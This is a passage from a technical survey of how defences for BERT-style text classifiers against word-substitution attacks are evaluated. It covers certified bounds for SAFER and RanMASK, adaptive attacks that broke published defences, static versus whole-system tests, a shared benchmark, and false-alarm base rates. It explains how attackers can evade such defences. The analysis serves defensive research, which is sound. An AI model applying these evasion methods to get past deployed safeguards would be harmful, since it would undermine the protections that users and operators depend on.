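RTD-Guard has a similar problem because ELECTRA is public too. An attacker could reject any substitute that ELECTRA flags, or keep replacing words until masking five tokens no longer changes the classifier's confidence much. These limits would make the attack harder but probably not impossible, since TextFooler still succeeded on many texts when Wang, Bao and colleagues required it to get past a different detector.

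## How to judge a reported robustness gain

If a defended classifier keeps 85% accuracy under TextFooler, a better attack might still reduce that accuracy, because TextFooler tries only a tiny fraction of the altered texts that its limits allow. As Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, an attack's failure to find an adversarial text doesn't mean that a more sophisticated attack would fail too.

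Write S(x) for the set of altered texts that an attacker is allowed to make from a text x. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which it gives the right label on every member of S(x). The set is usually far too large to check one by one, but two measurable numbers bracket the answer:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of texts that are robust. Evaluators can tighten it by running several attacks on each text and counting the text as robust only if all of them fail. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 300 of 1,000 texts, and another fools it on 200, including 100 that the first attack missed. Accuracy is 70% under the first attack and 80% under the second, but at most 60% of the texts are robust.

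Certified accuracy gives the lower bound. It is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate, which is a proof that nothing in S(x) can change the text's label. The inequality holds only if all three numbers refer to the same S(x), which is easy to overlook when comparing papers.

### A certificate for a known list of synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies the robustness of a classifier that votes over random substitutions. The classifier replaces every word with a random member of that word's list of up to 100 similar words, labels the result, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label.

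If an attacker replaces x with a synonym x′, SAFER draws from the list for x′ instead. The two lists largely overlap, so most draws could have come from either. Let q be the share of words that the lists have in common. If the attacker changes R words, the vote share of any label can move by at most

D = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

using the smallest overlap that a synonym of each word can produce. The right label may lose D and the runner-up may gain D, so the text is certified if the right label leads by more than 2D. With three replaceable words and overlaps of 95%, D is 14.3% and the lead has to exceed 28.5 percentage points. A vote of 70% to 30% survives any attack of this kind, but 60% to 40% may not.

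The calculation works with any classifier, needs only the votes on the original text, and covers every combination of substitutions at once. An older kind of certificate, interval bound propagation, passes the range of possible word vectors through the network layer by layer, but its bounds are too loose for a model as large as BERT.

On IMDb, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT, even though the attacker could change every word. Longer lists overlap more but damage the text more. With a convolutional network, lists of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Lists of 100 words gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and lists of 1,000 words gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

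The proof assumes that the attacker uses only synonyms from a table the defender knows, here words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Ye and colleagues conclude that accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, but TextFooler's original threshold is 0.7, so it can use words outside the table. *Searching for an Effective Defender* reports 39.5% accuracy for SAFER on IMDb under TextFooler, with different synonym sources for attack and defence. That attack used a larger S(x) than the proof assumes, so the result doesn't contradict the proof, but it does show that accuracy under real attacks can be far below 87.35%.

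### A certificate for any words

RanMASK, the defence by Zeng and colleagues that votes over randomly masked copies of a text, drops the assumption about synonyms.

Suppose an attacker changes one word of a ten-word text, and the defence leaves two words visible in each masked copy. There are 45 ways to choose two words from ten, and 36 of them leave out the changed word. In those 36, the masked copies of the attacked and original texts are identical, so the classifier gives them the same label. The attacker can influence only the other nine, or 20%. If 75% of the original's copies get the right label, at least 55% still do after the attack, so the right label keeps its majority.

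In general, for h words, k of them visible and d changed, the share of copies that contain at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two changed words in the example, Δ rises to 37.8%, and a 75% vote is no longer safe.

The published bound is slightly less strict. It subtracts βΔ instead of Δ, where β is the share of affected copies that originally had the right label, since only those can be lost. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by choosing the changed positions at random, found that it almost equalled the overall vote share, and used the vote share instead. An attacker doesn't choose positions at random, so the safe value is β = 1. In a 40-word news item with four words visible and five changed, Δ is 42.7%. The vote share must then exceed 92.7% with β = 1, but only 87.3% with the approximation.

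A long text has too many masked copies to classify them all, so the vote share is an estimate. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 5,000 more to certify it, and replaced the observed share with a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence. If 75% of the 5,000 copies vote for the label, that limit is about 74%.

RanMASK's proof holds whatever words the attacker substitutes, including misspellings, as long as the attacker changes at most d words and leaves the others in place, without inserting or deleting any. The drawback of such a broad guarantee is that it also covers changes of meaning. A classifier certified against any two changes to a short positive review must still label it positive after "brilliant" becomes "dreadful". In the journal version, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) add a condition that the altered text should keep its true label, but the bound does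 not depend on it.

Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the texts against any change of five words on AG News and two on SST-2. These numbers may each be one too high. As with MaskPure, a certificate requires more than half of the copies to contain no changed word, which a masking rate of 40% can't achieve even for one change. But Gietz and Kalita list RanMASK as certifying the median AG News text against one change at that rate. At masking rates of 60% and 70% they list two changes, where the requirement allows only one. The likely cause is the published procedure, which increases the number of changed words until the test fails and then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. If Zeng and colleagues ran it as printed, their main results should be four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

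TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News item, so even a five-word certificate doesn't rule out successful attacks. Hoang and colleagues measured 19.8% accuracy for RanMASK on AG News under MAYA, an attack that rewrites phrases as well as single words.

### A "certified" figure from 2025

The word "certified" doesn't always mean that someone has computed a certificate. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train networks to react less to small input changes by penalizing large entries in a matrix M. Each entry M_ij is an upper bound on the rate at which output i can change with input j, so changing the inputs by δ changes output i by at most Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ|.

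This bound could be used to certify the label of each text by checking that the largest possible change is too small to alter it. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDb, about 16.7 points above the 67.6% for interval bound propagation. But their results table lists both figures as a recurrent network's accuracy under the particle swarm attack, and the same network scored 76.8% under PWWS. The 84.3% is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, obtained from one attack. The experiments don't report how many texts passed a certification check.

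Researchers are still working on real certificates for related tasks. For example, *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank texts, such as those used in search engines.

### What happened in image classification

Most correction defences in the literature come without certificates, so readers have only the upper bound, and its value depends on the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed this for image classifiers. It examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven worked mainly by disrupting the gradients that image attacks follow, for example through randomness or steps that have no gradient. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

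Later papers often included their own adaptive attacks, but these tests could still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined, most of which had been tested this way. The original tests had tended to attack the wrong part of the system or stop too early. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for defences meant to protect language models against malicious prompts.

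Most word-substitution attacks use scores, not gradients, so the equivalent weakness is relying on misleading scores to stop them. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) describes a simple test for this. It took a classifier trained on randomly masked texts and varied the number of masked copies whose predictions were averaged. Averaging more copies gives a more exact estimate of what the classifier predicts, so it shouldn't make a robust classifier easier to attack. This classifier was most robust with a single copy and became more vulnerable as copies were added. The paper concludes that its robustness came "largely from attack obfuscation".

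The check isn't conclusive on its own. The purifier by Li, Song and Qiu did far better with ten refilled copies than with one, but averaging over the copies also removed errors that a single refill causes in any text. That benefit may have outweighed the help that averaging gave the attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list other warning signs. One is an attack that does better without access to the defence than with it, as happened with the random alterations that Wang, Bao and colleagues tested on SST-2. Another is an attack that still fails when it has no limits. For text, evaluators could check this by letting the attack replace any word with any other. Such an attack should nearly always succeed, and if it doesn't, something is misleading its search.

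### The case for static tests

Static tests cost much less than whole-system tests, and they have three better arguments in their favour.

If the operator of a spam filter keeps secret that it replaces rare words, spammers have no reason to avoid them. But an attack that can query the defence doesn't need to know how it works, as the whole-system test of FGWS showed. The static test also lets the attacker see the classifier's uncorrected scores but never the corrected output, whereas a deployed service returns only the corrected output.

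The operator can also limit queries or block accounts that send long runs of similar texts, though a spammer can spread the queries over many accounts. These measures are a good reason to test with a query limit, and evaluators could report accuracy at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. They are a weaker reason to use a static test, which gives the attacker unlimited queries to the classifier and none to the defence.

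Finally, real attackers may prepare their texts on another model and send only the finished versions. Static tests simulate this, and are harsher in one respect, because the attacker has an exact copy of the classifier instead of a rough substitute. However, someone who has a copy of the classifier can usually add the defence too. FGWS needs word counts, WordNet and public word embeddings, and many of the other methods use BERT or other public models. A static test therefore measures robustness only against an attacker who hasn't guessed that there is a defence or which one it is.

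Operators could reasonably rely on that for a while, particularly if they change the defence often. A robustness claim for a published method can't rest on it, because attackers can copy the method. A bad static result is enough to reject a defence without randomness, since access to the defence can only help a competent attacker. For a random defence, evaluators should run both tests and take the lower accuracy.

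### A benchmark with equal limits

Even whole-system results are hard to compare when each paper sets its own limits on the attacks. *Searching for an Effective Defender* put ten existing defences for BERT, and one of its own, under the same limits:

- sentence similarity of at least 0.84;
- at most 50 candidate substitutes per word;
- at most 30% of the words changed on AG News and 10% on IMDb;
- at most 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review.

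To set the limits on candidates and changed words, the researchers loosened each one until accuracy under attack stopped falling much. They attacked 1,000 texts per dataset. The table gives some of the results. "Adversarial texts in training" is ordinary adversarial training on finished texts. FreeLB++, the benchmark paper's own method, shifts word vectors during training.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDb, clean | IMDb, TextFooler | IMDb, BERT-Attack |
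|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial texts in training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

No defence kept much more than half of its clean accuracy. The ranking also depends on the dataset and the attack. RanMASK did better than SAFER on AG News but worse on IMDb, and it beat FreeLB++ only against BERT-Attack on AG News. Any of the three could look best or nearly best in a paper that reported only one attack on one dataset.

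The benchmark measured two effects that can inflate a result, one of which is the form of the output. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% when it averaged logits and 78.6% when it returned vote shares. For RanMASK with only 5% of the words masked, the figures were 21.5% and 68.6%. When nearly all variants agree, the vote shares hardly move, so the attack can't use them to find which substitutions help. With 90% masking the gap was smaller (37.9% and 47.9%), presumably because the variants disagree more often, which makes the vote shares more informative. The researchers recommend averaged logits for showing that a defence works, since there were no good attacks on voting at the time. However, SAFER's certificate applies to the vote, so the benchmark's main results are for a slightly different system from the one Ye and colleagues certified.

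A defence can also gain accuracy by sharing the attacker's synonyms. SAFER's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 46.6% when it used the attacker's list, and two other synonym-based defences gained 11 and 16 points. Hauser and colleagues gave their defence the same advantage, along with the attacker's similarity threshold.

The benchmark also has limits. Several of its creators also developed RanMASK, and they use the benchmark to promote FreeLB++. Only three of its eleven defences, SAFER, RanMASK and one other, combine predictions over several variants of a text, so it offers no direct comparison with most of the correction methods published since. Its attacks are all standard, and none was adapted to a particular defence.

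Comparisons can also easily end up with unequal attack limits when later papers copy earlier numbers. Bouri and Saoud compare their 90.6% under TextFooler on IMDb with figures that nearly all match the benchmark's, apart from rounding. The benchmark's attacks could change at most 10% of the words, while Bouri and Saoud say they used TextFooler's original settings, which have no such cap. They also list SAFER at 9.5%, where the benchmark has 39.5%. The looser settings should have made their own test harder, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily favour their method, but the gap can't be treated as a measured gain.

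Standard tools make tests easier to compare, but they can also limit them to older attacks. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested their method against TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, all from 2018 or 2019. They explain that TextAttack has "limited support for newer methods up to 2021". A defence that does well in 2025 may therefore have been tested only on attacks its designers could have studied for years.

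Their results still show that some defences achieve little even against old attacks. On SST-2, with TextAttack's default settings, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 6.3% without a defence, 7.6% with SAFER and 11.6% with AdvFooler, which adds noise inside the classifier. It was 30.4% with their own method, which removes the strongest shared direction from the word vectors of each text.

### When few texts are attacked

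Most test sets contain as many attacked texts as ordinary ones, or only attacked texts. Attacks are probably much rarer in real use, which changes how useful a given detection rate is.

If a is the share of incoming texts that someone has attacked, R the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

aR / (aR + (1 − a)F)

Mozes and colleagues report that FGWS detects 76.4% of PWWS attacks on IMDb and wrongly flags 9.3% of ordinary reviews. In a test set with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary reviews, 89% of the reviews it flags are attacks. If only one review in a hundred is attacked, 10,000 reviews include 100 attacks. FGWS would flag about 76 of these and miss about 24, and it would also flag about 921 of the 9,900 ordinary reviews. Only about 8% of the flagged reviews would then be attacks, so a moderator would have to read about thirteen of them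 to find one attack.

Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. Even with perfect detection, only 10% of alarms would be real if the false alarm rate stayed at 9.3%. For half the alarms to be real at a 76.4% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.8%. These figures assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. If they learned to avoid half of the detections, only about 4% of alarms would be real.

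A similar calculation applies to correction, which raises accuracy on attacked texts and lowers it on ordinary ones. If the gain is G points and the loss is L, correcting every text improves overall accuracy only when the attacked share exceeds L/(G + L). On IMDb, FGWS gained 34.4 points under PWWS and lost 0.2 on ordinary reviews, so it improves overall accuracy when more than about one text in 170 is attacked. On SST-2, it gained 20.8 points and lost 1.8, so the attacked share must exceed about one in thirteen.

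On a BERT that hasn't been retrained, the correction by Hauser and colleagues lowers accuracy on unattacked AG News texts by 6.7 points, so at least 9% of texts must be attacked before it helps overall, even against TextFooler. Retraining the classifier first reduces the loss and lowers that threshold considerably. The calculation weights all errors equally, and an operator who minds a missed phishing email more than a misfiled newsletter would accept a correction at a lower attack rate.

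### Five questions for each case

A reader can judge a reported gain by asking what the attacks could query, whether the defence was tested on attacks it hadn't been trained on, whether the attacks had the same limits with and without the defence, how much accuracy fell on ordinary texts, and whether a trivial method would have done as well. The table applies these questions to the main cases. "Classifier only" means a static test of the correction. "Missing" in the last column means that a comparison needed to interpret the result is absent.

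| Method | What the attacks could query | Attacks not used in training or tuning | Same limits with and without the defence | Loss on ordinary texts | Trivial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS (Mozes and colleagues) | Classifier only; others later tested the whole system | Random, genetic, PWWS | Yes | 0.2 points on IMDb, 1.8 on SST-2 | Replacing only unseen words, on older networks |
| Random synonyms after retraining (Hauser and colleagues) | Retrained classifier only | All, but with the attacker's embedding and threshold | Only for TextFooler, if compared with the original attacks | 6.7 points on AG News without retraining, less with it | Masking 5% of tokens |
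| Randomized Substitution and Vote (Wang, Xiong and He) | Whole system for one older network; classifier only for BERT | All | Yes | 0.3 points on AG News | Random masking |
| Rapid (Yang and Li) | Classifier only in the main tests | Four, with poor results against CLARE | Yes | Up to about 2 points, left out of the reported figures | Missing: switching the label of flagged texts when there are two labels |
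| ATINTER (Gupta and colleagues) | Whole system | Four, with almost no gain against BAE on SST-2 | Yes | 0.4 points on SST-2, 0.2 on AG News | ADFAR, itself a trained defence |
| Masking and refilling (Li, Song and Qiu) | Whole system | All | Yes, but with 12 candidates per word in the easier tests | 1.1 points on IMDb, 1.4 on AG News | One refilled copy instead of ten |
| MaskPure (Gietz and Kalita) | Whole system | All | Yes, but only the undefended classifier revealed its scores in the best result | At most 0.3 points on AG News | Missing: an undefended classifier that hides its scores |
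| GPT-3.5 rewriting (Moraffah and colleagues) | Classifier only | All | No, it compares static results with whole-system ones | Not reported | A plain request for a paraphrase |
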